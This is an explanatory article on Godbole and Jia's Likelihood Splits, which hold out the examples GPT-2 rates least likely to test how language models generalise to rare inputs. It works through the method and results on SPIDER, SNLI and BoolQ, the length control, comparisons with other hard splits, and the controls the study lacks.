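# Likelihood Splits: Godbole and Jia's test of how language systems handle rare inputs

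## How does a Likelihood Split differ from an ordinary test set?

A Likelihood Split divides a dataset so that a language system trains on common utterances and is tested on rare ones. Ameya Godbole and Robin Jia of the University of Southern California proposed it in October 2022, in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*. They claim that standard evaluation overstates how well systems handle rare utterances, since systems make many more errors on a Likelihood Split than on a random split.

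Language systems learn from examples that each pair an input, such as a question, with the right output. Whoever builds the dataset sets some of these pairs aside as the test set. The system learns from the rest, the training set, and its accuracy on the test set estimates how well it will do on new inputs. The pairs are usually divided at random. This is called a random split, and it gives both sets the same distribution, so whatever is common in one is common in the other.

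Language has a long tail of many inputs that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system receives. The common inputs are called the head. A random test set includes some tail inputs, but a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on them. For example, if a tenth of the test set is tail, a system that gets 95% of the head right but only half of the tail still scores 90.5%.

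The examples in an ordinary test set may also repeat the training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked at three popular collections of factual questions, all divided at random. No question appeared word for word in both the training and test sets. But when annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each collection, they found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". On one of the collections, BART, a pretrained language model with no documents to consult, got 67.6% of the repeated questions right, but only 0.8% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. A program that only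 looked up the most similar training question and returned its answer did about as well overall as BART (26.7% against 26.5%). Godbole and Jia use other datasets, so these percentages don't apply to their work, but they show how much of a respectable score can come from repetition.

Shortcuts also work on a randomly split test set. If the people who wrote the examples tended to use a certain word for a certain label, a model can learn the word instead of the task, and this will work just as well on the test set because the same people wrote it. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) even argue that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature of the input and the label is spurious. A Likelihood Split has no step that removes such correlations, so one can only hope that they help less on unusual sentences.

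Godbole and Jia argue that the usual ways of collecting data over-sample common inputs, for instance by taking only popular web pages or frequent search queries. If so, a random test set has an even smaller share of rare inputs than ordinary use does. Re-dividing the data can't add utterances that nobody collected, as they concede, but it can put the rare ones that were collected into the test set.

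### Earlier ways of making a test harder

Godbole and Jia find a fault in each earlier approach to building harder tests. Hand-written tests, in which people compose new inputs to probe a particular behaviour, take a lot of manual work, often by experts. In adversarial data collection, annotators write examples meant to fool a strong model, which may cover only a narrow range of that model's weaknesses. Adversarial filtering uses a model to identify and remove the easy examples in an existing dataset, which can penalise that model more than others. Tests on a new domain may require skills that the training data could never have taught. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) call a test fair only if the training data suffice for the generalization it requires. Other splits test a single skill. Those in *Compositional Generalization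 and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) test whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and they work only for the few tasks where one can say what the parts are.

The problems with filtering may also affect a Likelihood Split, since both use a model to pick the test examples. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed depending on which model was the filter, and a model did much worse when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. The remaining examples were also disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed.

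In Godbole and Jia's design, by contrast, the model that picks the test examples never attempts the task. It only rates how likely the input text is. This removes the most direct source of unfairness but not every possible one, since a model might still be bad at processing the sentences it rates as unlikely.

Godbole and Jia can't guarantee that a Likelihood Split meets Geiger and colleagues' condition either. They argue that because all the examples in a dataset come from one collection procedure, the training part is more likely to contain what a system must learn for the test part than if someone had collected the test separately.

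### The three tasks

They try the method on three existing datasets. The first is SPIDER, for which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, had eleven students write 10,181 questions about 200 databases, each with a matching query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For the question "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" the right output is:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`

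Turning a sentence into a formal program like this is called semantic parsing. Only 5,693 of the queries are distinct, so a random split will often put two questions that share a query on opposite sides. In the main setting that Yu and colleagues propose, all the questions about a given database go into either training or testing. Godbole and Jia pool the questions and split them again, so a system may well have trained on other questions about the same database. They are interested in rare utterances, and treat unfamiliar databases as a separate problem.

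SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The caption is the premise, and the new sentences are hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order. For example, with the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is labeled entailment.

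BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The paragraph mentions that they reached the finals once and lost, so a reader can infer that the answer is no. A question stayed in the dataset only if a Wikipedia page was among the first five search results. This filter probably favours common inputs.

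### Scoring and dividing

A Likelihood Split involves two models. The task model is trained on the training part and evaluated on the test part. The scoring model determines which examples go into each part. Godbole and Jia use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for scoring, mostly in its medium size.

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Godbole and Jia take the logarithms of these probabilities and add them up. For an input x with tokens w₁ to wₙ, the score is:

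s(x) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Probabilities are at most 1, so no term in the sum is positive. With natural logarithms, a token of probability one half lowers the score by about 0.7, and a token of probability one in a hundred lowers it by about 4.6. A lower total means the text is less likely under the model.

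The rest is mostly sorting. For a dataset D and a fraction p that the test-maker wants to hold out:

1. Compute s(x) for every example.
2. Hold out the fraction p of the examples with the lowest scores.
3. Use everything else as the training set.

A Likelihood Split uses the likelihood GPT-2 assigns to an utterance as a proxy for how likely that utterance is in real use. Godbole and Jia hypothesize that language models learn which fine-grained features of language are rare, because doing so improves their predictions. That seems reasonable for words and sentence patterns. But the likelihoods GPT-2 assigns depend on the text it was trained on, and an utterance that is rare there could be routine for the users of a particular system.

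The scores can be computed in two ways, which deal with this differently. The prompted split uses GPT-2 unchanged and puts a short instruction before the text. For SPIDER the instruction is "write a database question:", and only the tokens of the question count towards the score. Without a cue like this, GPT-2 might rate every database question as unlikely simply because it is a database question.

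For the fine-tuned split, Godbole and Jia first train GPT-2 on the dataset so that it learns what the inputs are like. A model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on, so scoring those same examples would make them look more common than they are. To avoid this, they divide the dataset at random into k = 3 parts, or folds, train a copy of GPT-2 on two of them, and use it to score the third. They do this three times, once for each fold, so that every example is scored by a copy that never trained on it.

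The two variants define rarity somewhat differently. People rarely phrase questions like SPIDER's "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" outside a database course, so the unchanged GPT-2 might well give this one a low score even with the prompt. A copy trained on thousands of SPIDER questions will presumably score it higher, and will give low scores to questions that are unusual for the dataset.

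Each input in SNLI and BoolQ consists of two texts, and Godbole and Jia score only the second, given the first. For BoolQ, they prompt GPT-2 with the passage and a request to ask a question about it, then score the question. This makes sense because an ordinary-looking question can be a strange one to ask about a particular passage. For SNLI, they score the hypothesis, and the prompt contains both the premise and the label. Including the label means that a false hypothesis is scored as a false statement, so it doesn't get a low score just for contradicting the premise. The BoolQ prompt leaves out the answer. Godbole and Jia say they chose whatever seemed most natural for each dataset, before seeing any task model's results.

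Godbole and Jia chose the number of folds arbitrarily, so they also tried five. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.90 on SPIDER, 0.96 on BoolQ and 0.99 on SNLI, and roughly 80%, 89% and 92% of the held-out examples stayed the same. Replacing medium GPT-2 with the large version changed 16% of the held-out SPIDER examples in the fine-tuned split and 10% in the prompted one. The broad ordering is therefore stable, but examples near the cut-off fall on one side or the other partly by chance.

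### Controlling for length

Every additional token can only lower the sum, so long texts tend to get low scores however ordinary they are. A plain Likelihood Split is therefore to some extent a test on long inputs. To separate the two, Godbole and Jia also make a length-controlled split, in which they first group the examples by length and then hold out the lowest-scoring fraction p within each group. (For SNLI and BoolQ the length is that of the second text only.)

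In a hypothetical example, a test-maker has three short queries and three long ones and wants to hold out a third of them.

| Invented query | Tokens | Score s(x) | Score per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short 1 | 5 | -14 | -2.8 |
| Short 2 | 5 | -17 | -3.4 |
| Short 3 | 5 | -26 | -5.2 |
| Long 1 | 15 | -30 | -2.0 |
| Long 2 | 15 | -33 | -2.2 |
| Long 3 | 15 | -45 | -3.0 |

The plain split holds out the two queries with the lowest scores, -33 and -45, both of which are long. It leaves out the short query at -26, although that score is unusually low for a short query and -33 is ordinary for a long one. The length-controlled split holds out the lowest-scoring query from each length group, which gives -26 and -45.

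Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability per token. Perplexity, a standard measure, is this average with the sign reversed and the exponential taken, so that high perplexity means unexpected text. Godbole and Jia considered this approach but found that it over-corrected, and short examples ended up in the evaluation set. In the table, too, the two lowest averages, -5.2 and -3.4, both come from short queries. This is probably because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, since they have little context before them, and they make up most of a short text.

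With two ways of scoring, each with or without length control, every dataset yields four Likelihood Splits.

### Adjustments and sizes

Sorting by score alone could produce a test that is hard for uninteresting reasons, so Godbole and Jia adjust the split for each dataset. For SPIDER, they adopt Shaw and colleagues' rule that every atom in the held-out queries must occur at least once in training. An atom is a single SQL token, such as a column name or a function. Without this rule, a task model might have to produce a name it had never seen in training. Shaw and colleagues found unseen atoms in 6.2% of the test examples in a random split of SPIDER and in 27.4% in a split by length. To satisfy the rule, Godbole and Jia swap examples between the training and held-out sets, so the held-out set is no longer strictly the lowest-scoring one.

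For SNLI and BoolQ, Godbole and Jia split the examples of each label separately and then combine the parts, to keep the label proportions of the original data. About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so a test set with mostly "no" answers would measure something other than rarity.

Bowman and colleagues split SNLI so that each photo caption occurs in only one part of the dataset. A Likelihood Split ranks the pairs individually, so the same caption can appear in training with one hypothesis and in the test set with another. This probably makes the test a little easier, if it has any effect.

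The last adjustment concerns the development set, a third group of examples that researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Godbole and Jia draw it at random from the held-out part, so it resembles the test set. If it contained common inputs instead, researchers would pick the version of the model that does best on those, which could make models look worse at generalizing than they are. Drawing it from the held-out part does help the task models slightly, because researchers select them using rare examples, although the models never train on these examples.

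The final sizes are as follows.

| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | Share held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIDER | 5,966 | 1,034 | 1,034 | 26% |
| SNLI | 549,018 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.5% |
| BoolQ | 7,617 | 2,540 | 2,540 | 40% |

The totals are smaller than in the original datasets because Godbole and Jia could use only examples with public answers. They also dropped about 1,100 pairs from SNLI, mostly ones where the annotators had reached no majority on the label.

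The share of examples held out roughly follows the proportions of each original dataset, and it varies widely. On SNLI, the held-out examples are the least likely 3.5%. On BoolQ, they are the least likely two-fifths, which includes many questions that aren't rare. A smaller drop in accuracy on BoolQ than on SNLI could therefore come simply from the larger share held out.

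## How much accuracy do models lose on the harder splits?

Every model that Godbole and Jia trained did worse on every Likelihood Split than on a random split of the same dataset. The loss ranges from about 2 to about 19 points of accuracy, depending on the task, model and split variant.

For SPIDER, Godbole and Jia mainly used T5, a pretrained language model that they trained to turn questions into SQL queries. They also trained GPT-2 on this task to see whether the model used to make the split would do unusually badly on it. For SNLI and BoolQ, they used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, pretrained models that they trained to assign a text one of a fixed set of labels. They trained each of the four models in two sizes.

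These were strong systems in 2022. In March of that year, Yu and colleagues released a plain T5 model for SPIDER and called it state of the art. When Phang and colleagues trained 18 models on the original SNLI split, the best reached 93.1%, with ELECTRA-large at 92.7% and RoBERTa-large at 91.8%. Models of this kind still do well on SNLI. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) measured 93.1% for RoBERTa-large, against 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had no SNLI training for the test. For SPIDER's database questions, however, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, cite a result of 91.2% for a newer kind of system, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview. That agent solved only 17.0% of the tasks in the much harder Spider 2.0. The SPIDER results below therefore describe the systems of 2022, and current ones may behave differently.

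On SPIDER, a query counts as correct if it matches the reference query, ignoring differences such as the order of conditions. A query with a different structure can therefore count as wrong even if it returns the right rows. On SNLI and BoolQ, accuracy is the share of correct labels. This table gives the accuracy (in %) of the larger model of each kind.

| Dataset and task model | Random | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, length-controlled | Prompted | Prompted, length-controlled |
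| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 73.5 |
| SPIDER, GPT-2-medium | 69.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 50.9 | 64.5 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa-large | 90.5 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 80.6 |

### The headline percentages

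Godbole and Jia's headline figures are percentage increases in error rate relative to the random split. T5-base gets 78.6% of SPIDER right on the random split and 66.0% on the fine-tuned split, so its error rate rises from 21.4% to 34.0%, an increase of 59%. On SNLI, ELECTRA-large's error rate rises from 9.0% to 17.4%, up 93%. On BoolQ, RoBERTa-large's rises from 15.6% to 20.7%, up 33%.

SNLI has the largest percentage increase in errors, even though SPIDER loses the most points of accuracy (12.6 against SNLI's 8.4). ELECTRA-large makes so few errors on SNLI's random split that another 8.4 points nearly doubles its error rate. This low starting rate also makes the 93% increase imprecise. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three random splits. If the random-split error rate were 1.3 points higher, the increase would be 69%, and if it were 1.3 points lower, 126%.

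The percentages also depend on the model. Godbole and Jia quote the most accurate of their four models for SNLI, but for BoolQ they quote RoBERTa-large, whose errors increase the most. ELECTRA-large is more accurate than RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, and its errors rise by 20%. RoBERTa-base's errors rise by 13%.

The variant of the split matters at least as much. On the prompted split of SPIDER, T5-base's errors rise by 84%, but by only 24% with length control. On the prompted split of BoolQ, ELECTRA-large loses just 1.8 points, which isn't much more than chance could produce on a test of 2,540 questions.

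The losses in points vary less between models. On the fine-tuned split, the four models lose between 11.0 and 12.9 points on SPIDER, between 8.1 and 10.4 on SNLI, and between 2.9 and 5.1 on BoolQ. BoolQ has the smallest losses, as one would expect from its large held-out share. Size seems to help on SNLI, where the large models lose about 8 points and the base models about 10, but the other two tasks show no such pattern.

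Godbole and Jia tuned T5-base's training settings, such as the learning rate, on a random split and then reused them everywhere, which may slightly inflate the accuracy losses on SPIDER. Tuning the settings on a Likelihood Split might have recovered some of the accuracy, though probably not 12 points.

### Length and shortcuts

Controlling for length makes the SPIDER splits easier. T5-base recovers 5.3 of the 12.6 points it lost on the fine-tuned split and 12.9 of the 18.0 it lost on the prompted split. Longer questions tend to need longer queries, and models trained on short outputs are bad at writing long ones. When Shaw and colleagues tested T5 on inputs longer than any in training, its outputs were hardly longer than the longest it had trained on.

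Length is a bigger problem in the prompted split because the unchanged GPT-2 puts more long questions into the test set. Training GPT-2 on SPIDER weakens the link between length and likelihood. When length is controlled for, the prompted split is easier for T5-base, which scores 73.5% on it and 71.3% on the split made with the trained GPT-2.

Length control has a different effect on SNLI and BoolQ, where the output is a single label however long the input is. It makes the fine-tuned split of SNLI harder for all four models, by 1.0 to 3.2 points. On the fine-tuned split of BoolQ, the change is half a point or less and ELECTRA-base gains slightly, so the change may be noise. The prompted split of BoolQ becomes harder for all four models, by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

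A likely explanation is that length control replaces some long but ordinary texts with short, unusual ones. The short, unusual texts are harder if length itself doesn't lower accuracy.

Godbole and Jia also trained RoBERTa-large on the SNLI hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a model can beat the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing only by using shortcuts. This model scored 70.2% on the random split and 64.6% on the fine-tuned split, so shortcuts help somewhat less on the fine-tuned split but still work well. On the length-controlled prompted split it scored 69.6%, almost the same as on the random split. RoBERTa-large with the premise loses 6.2 points there, so most of that loss must have a cause other than weaker shortcuts.

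### Other hard splits of SPIDER

For comparison, Godbole and Jia made three existing kinds of hard split for semantic parsing from the same 8,034 SPIDER questions.

The length split holds out the longest questions. T5-base gets 50.0% on it, the lowest score it has on any split.

The template split tests query structures that never occur in training. A template is a query with its specific names removed. For example, the query that counts cars with more than 4 cylinders has the same template as one that counts singers older than 30. Godbole and Jia group the questions by template and hold out whole groups at random until the test set is large enough. T5-base gets 60.1% accuracy on this split.

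The third split is called TMCD, for target maximum compound divergence, and comes from Shaw and colleagues. A compound is a structure made from several atoms, such as `longest(river)`, which in one query language combines `longest` and `river`. TMCD makes the compounds in training and testing as different as possible. The measure of difference is:

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is compound k's share of the compounds in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compounds in common.

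Because the exponents are unequal, the sum depends more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. For example, a compound that makes up 10% of the test compounds adds 0.1 to the sum if it also makes up 10% of the training compounds, about 0.06 if it makes up only 0.1% of them, and nothing if it is absent from training.

The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs in training. It then makes swaps that raise D until it can find no more. T5-base gets 66.2% accuracy on the resulting split.

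The fine-tuned split (66.0%) is about as hard for T5-base as the TMCD split, and the prompted split (60.6%) is about as hard as the template split. They are this hard even though GPT-2 scores each question without the SQL, while the template and TMCD splits are built directly from it.

The comparison with the template split isn't quite even, though, because the template method doesn't follow the rule against unseen atoms that Likelihood Splits and TMCD do. In Shaw and colleagues' own template split of SPIDER, 30.3% of the test examples contained an unseen atom. T5-base got 53.9% of those right and 61.6% of the others.

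Shaw and colleagues also tried a T5 with 3 billion parameters instead of 220 million. They used a smaller part of SPIDER, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Godbole and Jia's. The larger model raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.6% on a random split and from 60.9% to 69.6% on TMCD, but it still made about twice as many errors on TMCD as on the random split. Godbole and Jia didn't train a T5 of that size, so it's unknown whether one would narrow the gap on a Likelihood Split.

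### Is the test unfair to the model that made it?

Adversarial filtering, as Phang and colleagues found, is hardest on models that share a pretrained base with the filter. When they filtered the test data with a model's own base, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking and none rose. (The weakest had no room to fall.)

They found something similar in ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to fool particular models. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-large, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it.

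Godbole and Jia claim that a Likelihood Split doesn't put the model used to make it at a particular disadvantage. If it did, GPT-2 should fall further behind T5 on the splits made with GPT-2 than on the others. T5-base leads GPT-2-medium by 9.3 points on the random split and by 8.8, 11.4, 9.7 and 9.0 points on the four splits made with GPT-2-medium. On the length, template and TMCD splits, which were made without GPT-2, the lead is between 8.7 and 10.1 points.

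Only the 11.4-point lead on the length-controlled fine-tuned split stands out. With 1,034 test questions, a 2-point change in the lead could easily be chance. GPT-2-medium also does well on Godbole and Jia's main measure, the percentage increase in errors. Its errors rise by 39% on the fine-tuned split, compared with 59% for T5-base, and they also rise less than T5-base's on the other three splits.

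The ranking of the models is just as steady. On all three tasks, the four models rank in the same order on each of the four Likelihood Splits as on the random split, except that ELECTRA-base and RoBERTa-large tie on the random split of SNLI. Phang and colleagues' rankings changed a great deal, but they compared 18 models, many of them within a point or two of each other, which is a much harder test of stability than comparing four. Still, in these results, a random split gives a misleading idea of how accurate the models are on unlikely inputs, but not of which one is best.

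The fairness check covers only SPIDER, because Godbole and Jia didn't train GPT-2 on SNLI or BoolQ. A later study of a related method gives some reason to repeat the check on other datasets. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) trained models to detect hate speech, grouped the examples by the models' internal representations, and held out whole groups. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three, but slightly harder for the model used to make it.

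That method depends on a model that has learned the task. GPT-2 hasn't learned the task when it scores SPIDER questions, so a penalty is less likely there. This is less clear for SNLI, because the scoring prompt includes the label.

### Changing the scoring model or the folds

Godbole and Jia repeated the SPIDER experiments with GPT-2-large as the scoring model instead of GPT-2-medium. The two models' scores correlate at 0.96 when both are fine-tuned and at 0.99 when both are prompted, and most of the held-out examples stay the same. But T5-base gets 61.8% on the new fine-tuned split, 4.2 points lower than before, which would raise its relative error increase from 59% to 79%. On the other three variants its accuracy changes by 1.5 to 2.4 points, and the prompted split becomes easier. Part of these changes is probably sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for a single score on a test set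 of this size.

Fine-tuning the scoring model with five folds instead of three also changes the results slightly. T5-base's accuracy on SPIDER drops from 66.0% to 64.8%, or from 71.3% to 69.2% with length control. ELECTRA-large gains 0.4 points on BoolQ. Godbole and Jia write that RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI changes by at most 0.9 points, but their results include a drop of 2.1 points for RoBERTa-base with length control. ELECTRA-large improves from 82.6% to 84.0% on the fine-tuned split of SNLI, so the 93% increase in its error rate would have been 78% with five folds. Accuracy is still lower than on the random split in all of these reruns.

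## Why are the low-likelihood examples harder?

The low-likelihood examples differ from the rest in several ways. Godbole and Jia looked for these differences by comparing each split's development set with its training set, and did not examine the test sets.

On SPIDER, Godbole and Jia called a word rare if it occurs at most once per million words in a frequency list for American English, which gave 561 words. To see what chance would produce, they made 500 random splits and calculated the share of rare words in each development set. The share is larger in the Likelihood Splits than in the random splits, especially in the prompted one. In the length, template and TMCD splits, it is closer to the random values.

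The held-out questions also have more complicated sentence structures. Godbole and Jia measured this partly with the Yngve score, which roughly counts how many phrases are still unfinished at each word. The SQL is harder too. SPIDER includes a tool that grades queries from easy to extra hard by counting features such as joins and nested queries. In the prompted split, 25.4% of the development queries are extra hard, compared with 16.4% in a random split. Controlling for length shrinks the differences in sentence structure and SQL, but the held-out questions then contain an even larger share of rare words.

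SNLI's held-out examples are longer than its training examples, with more rare words, more complex syntax and a higher reading level. With length control, however, the held-out hypotheses are syntactically simpler than the training ones, yet the split is harder for models, so complex syntax can't be the reason there. Rare words may be part of the reason, since their share goes up. Godbole and Jia did not do this analysis for BoolQ.

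### New combinations in the SQL

Unfamiliar compounds make TMCD hard, but they don't seem to explain why the SPIDER likelihood splits are hard. The fine-tuned split is about as hard for T5-base as TMCD, yet its compound divergence is only 0.054, barely above the random split's 0.046 and far below TMCD's 0.322.

New compounds may still matter. A compound absent from training adds almost its whole share to the divergence, so the prompted split's divergence of 0.056 means that at most about 6% of its development compounds are novel. But a query usually contains several compounds, and one mistake makes the whole query wrong. In the prompted split, 43.6% of the development questions need at least one novel compound, compared with 25.5% in the random split.

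Even splits designed around a particular skill can be hard for other reasons. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) found that splits built on the same idea of compositionality, including TMCD, produced model rankings that hardly matched across datasets.

### How much of the drop do these differences explain?

Godbole and Jia checked whether harder SQL or novel compounds could account for T5-base's lower accuracy on the prompted split. Its development-set accuracy is 64.8% on the prompted split and 80.6% on the random split. The table breaks down both figures (all numbers in %).

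| Development questions | Share, random | Accuracy, random | Share, prompted | Accuracy, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy SQL | 22.5 | 92.3 | 7.7 | 81.3 |
| Medium SQL | 40.9 | 82.3 | 43.5 | 71.6 |
| Hard SQL | 20.1 | 78.4 | 23.3 | 60.1 |
| Extra hard SQL | 16.4 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 52.5 |
| With a novel compound | 25.5 | 61.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Without one | 74.5 | 87.1 | 56.4 | 79.8 |

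Suppose the prompted split were harder only because it has more of the difficult SQL. T5-base should then keep its random-split accuracy within each category, and only the shares should change:

0.077 × 92.3 + 0.435 × 82.3 + 0.233 × 78.4 + 0.254 × 62.9 ≈ 77.15

So harder SQL predicts a drop of about 3.5 points, or 22% of the actual drop. The same calculation with novel compounds predicts an accuracy of 75.9%, a drop of 4.7 points, or 30% of the actual drop. These percentages can't simply be added, because complicated queries are more likely to contain a novel compound.

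One can also reverse the calculation by giving the prompted split the random split's shares of each type of example and keeping its own accuracies. SQL difficulty then still accounts for about 3.5 points, but novel compounds account for 6.3, or 40% of the drop. Much of the drop remains unexplained either way. Even on easy queries, T5-base does 11 points worse on the prompted split than on the random split.

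Length probably explains much of the remaining difficulty, since controlling for it recovers most of T5-base's loss on the prompted split, though some of this effect overlaps with those of the SQL and the compounds. Projections on a length-controlled split would be more informative, because the remaining loss there must have some other cause, but Godbole and Jia report them only for the prompted split without length control. They concede that the properties they studied don't fully explain the difficulty. Züfle and colleagues likewise found no single surface property that clearly predicted difficulty in their own splits.

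### Testing on the head instead

The models might do badly on any test set whose likelihoods differ from those in training. To check this, Godbole and Jia reversed the splits, training the models on the less likely examples and testing them on the most likely ones. The table gives accuracies (in %) without length control.

| Dataset and task model | Random | Fine-tuned split | Reversed split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
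| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.9 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.8 |

With length control, the accuracies on the reversed splits are 81.5%, 97.4% and 86.8%, so a shift in likelihood is not harmful in itself. Godbole and Jia conclude that "generalizing specifically to the tail" makes their splits difficult.

The result doesn't establish that conclusion, because reversing a split changes both the training data and the test data. High accuracy on the reversed splits is consistent with two explanations. The models might do badly on the tail because they haven't trained on anything like it, which is what a generalization test is supposed to measure. Or the tail examples might be hard whatever a model has trained on, for instance because they need longer answers or have wrong labels.

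The reversed splits suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. After training without the head, T5-base does 5.3 points better on the head of SPIDER than it does on a random split. ELECTRA-large does 5.7 points better on SNLI, though about the same on BoolQ. If examples were hard only when a model hadn't trained on similar ones, the models should have done worse on the head. So the head examples of SPIDER and SNLI are probably easier in themselves, unless rare examples are better to learn from. And if the head is easier than average, some of the other examples must be harder than average, even for a model that has trained on all kinds.

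### The missing control

Separating the two explanations requires keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes this kind of control. In one of its tasks, models trained on photos of fields in Europe must find heads of wheat in photos from other places. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to find. A comparison with a random split can't separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliar photos, because the test photos differ as well. So the researchers replaced some of the training photos with photos from the test regions and tested again on those regions. Accuracy was 63.3%, against 49.6% without the replacement, so most or all of the 13.7-point gap came from the training data.

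Godbole and Jia don't report such a control, although their data would allow it. For SPIDER, one could move most of the development set's 1,034 rare questions into the training set, remove an equal number of common ones, and use the same test set of rare questions as before. If T5-base then scored around 79%, as on the random split, its 12.6-point loss would come from not having trained on rare questions, whereas if it stayed at 66%, the questions themselves would be hard.

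Another check would take even less compute because it needs no new training. The random test sets already contain some tail examples, and the models tested on them have trained on other tail examples. One could calculate their accuracy on the tail examples alone. SPIDER's random test set should contain about 270 of these, SNLI's 350 and BoolQ's 1,000. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2023) did something close to this with models of program code, evaluating them separately on the half of a test set with the rarer outputs and the half with the more common ones.

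A statistical method might seem to make the extra experiment unnecessary. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's increase in error into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and S is a distribution of inputs that are common in both. R_P is the model's expected error on a given input if the right answer follows the pattern of the training data, and R_Q is the expected error if it follows the pattern of the test data. E is the average over a distribution's inputs. The first part of the increase in error comes from inputs that are harder but still familiar, the second from a change in the right answers, and the third from inputs that are rare or absent in training.

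The method needs some overlap between the training and test inputs, or S doesn't exist. A plain Likelihood Split has no overlap in likelihood, because it puts everything below a cut-off on one side. Cai and colleagues allow comparisons on other features, so one could use length or SQL difficulty, which do overlap. But the second part would then include whatever those features fail to capture, without explaining it.

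Their third part also mixes the two explanations. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people have a job, using only data on people aged 25 or under, and tested it on the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to the other two parts. But training a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population only from 66% to 73%, recovering less than half of the loss. This is presumably because employment is harder to predict for older people than for the younger group, most of whom are still in school. If the tail of SPIDER is also inherently harder, a model would still do badly on it after training on plenty of rare questions.

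### Wrong and disputed labels

A Likelihood Split of SNLI might select for mislabeled examples, which would make the test set harder for an uninteresting reason. The scoring prompt includes the label, so GPT-2 will probably give a low score to a hypothesis that doesn't fit its label, and that makes the example more likely to end up in the test set.

Godbole and Jia looked at errors that RoBERTa-large made on the length-controlled fine-tuned split. In one, the premise has a performer jumping off the stage into a crowd of fans, and the hypothesis is "The artist is crowdsurfing." RoBERTa-large predicted neutral, apparently because it had not learned the word "crowdsurfing", which is the kind of failure the split is meant to find. In another example, labeled entailment, someone had typed "crown" instead of "crowd" in "There is a crown outdoors." In a third, a man with a blue tie talks into a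 microphone, and the dataset labels "High winds will interfere with microphone recording" as entailed. RoBERTa-large's prediction, neutral, is surely better. Godbole and Jia write that ambiguous or incorrect labels cause a small fraction of the errors, but they give no count.

Human accuracy gives a rough idea of how much this matters. About a tenth of the SNLI pairs have labels from five people, and individuals agree with the majority label 88.7% of the time on random splits and 83.6% on the fine-tuned split. That is a drop of 5.1 points, compared with 8.4 for ELECTRA-large. Human errors rise by about 45%, and ELECTRA-large's rise by 93%. The annotators never trained on the head of SNLI, so their drop can't come from a lack of rare training examples. Some of the held-out examples must be harder in themselves or have worse labels. On the other three variants, the human drop is between 38%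 and 69% of ELECTRA-large's.

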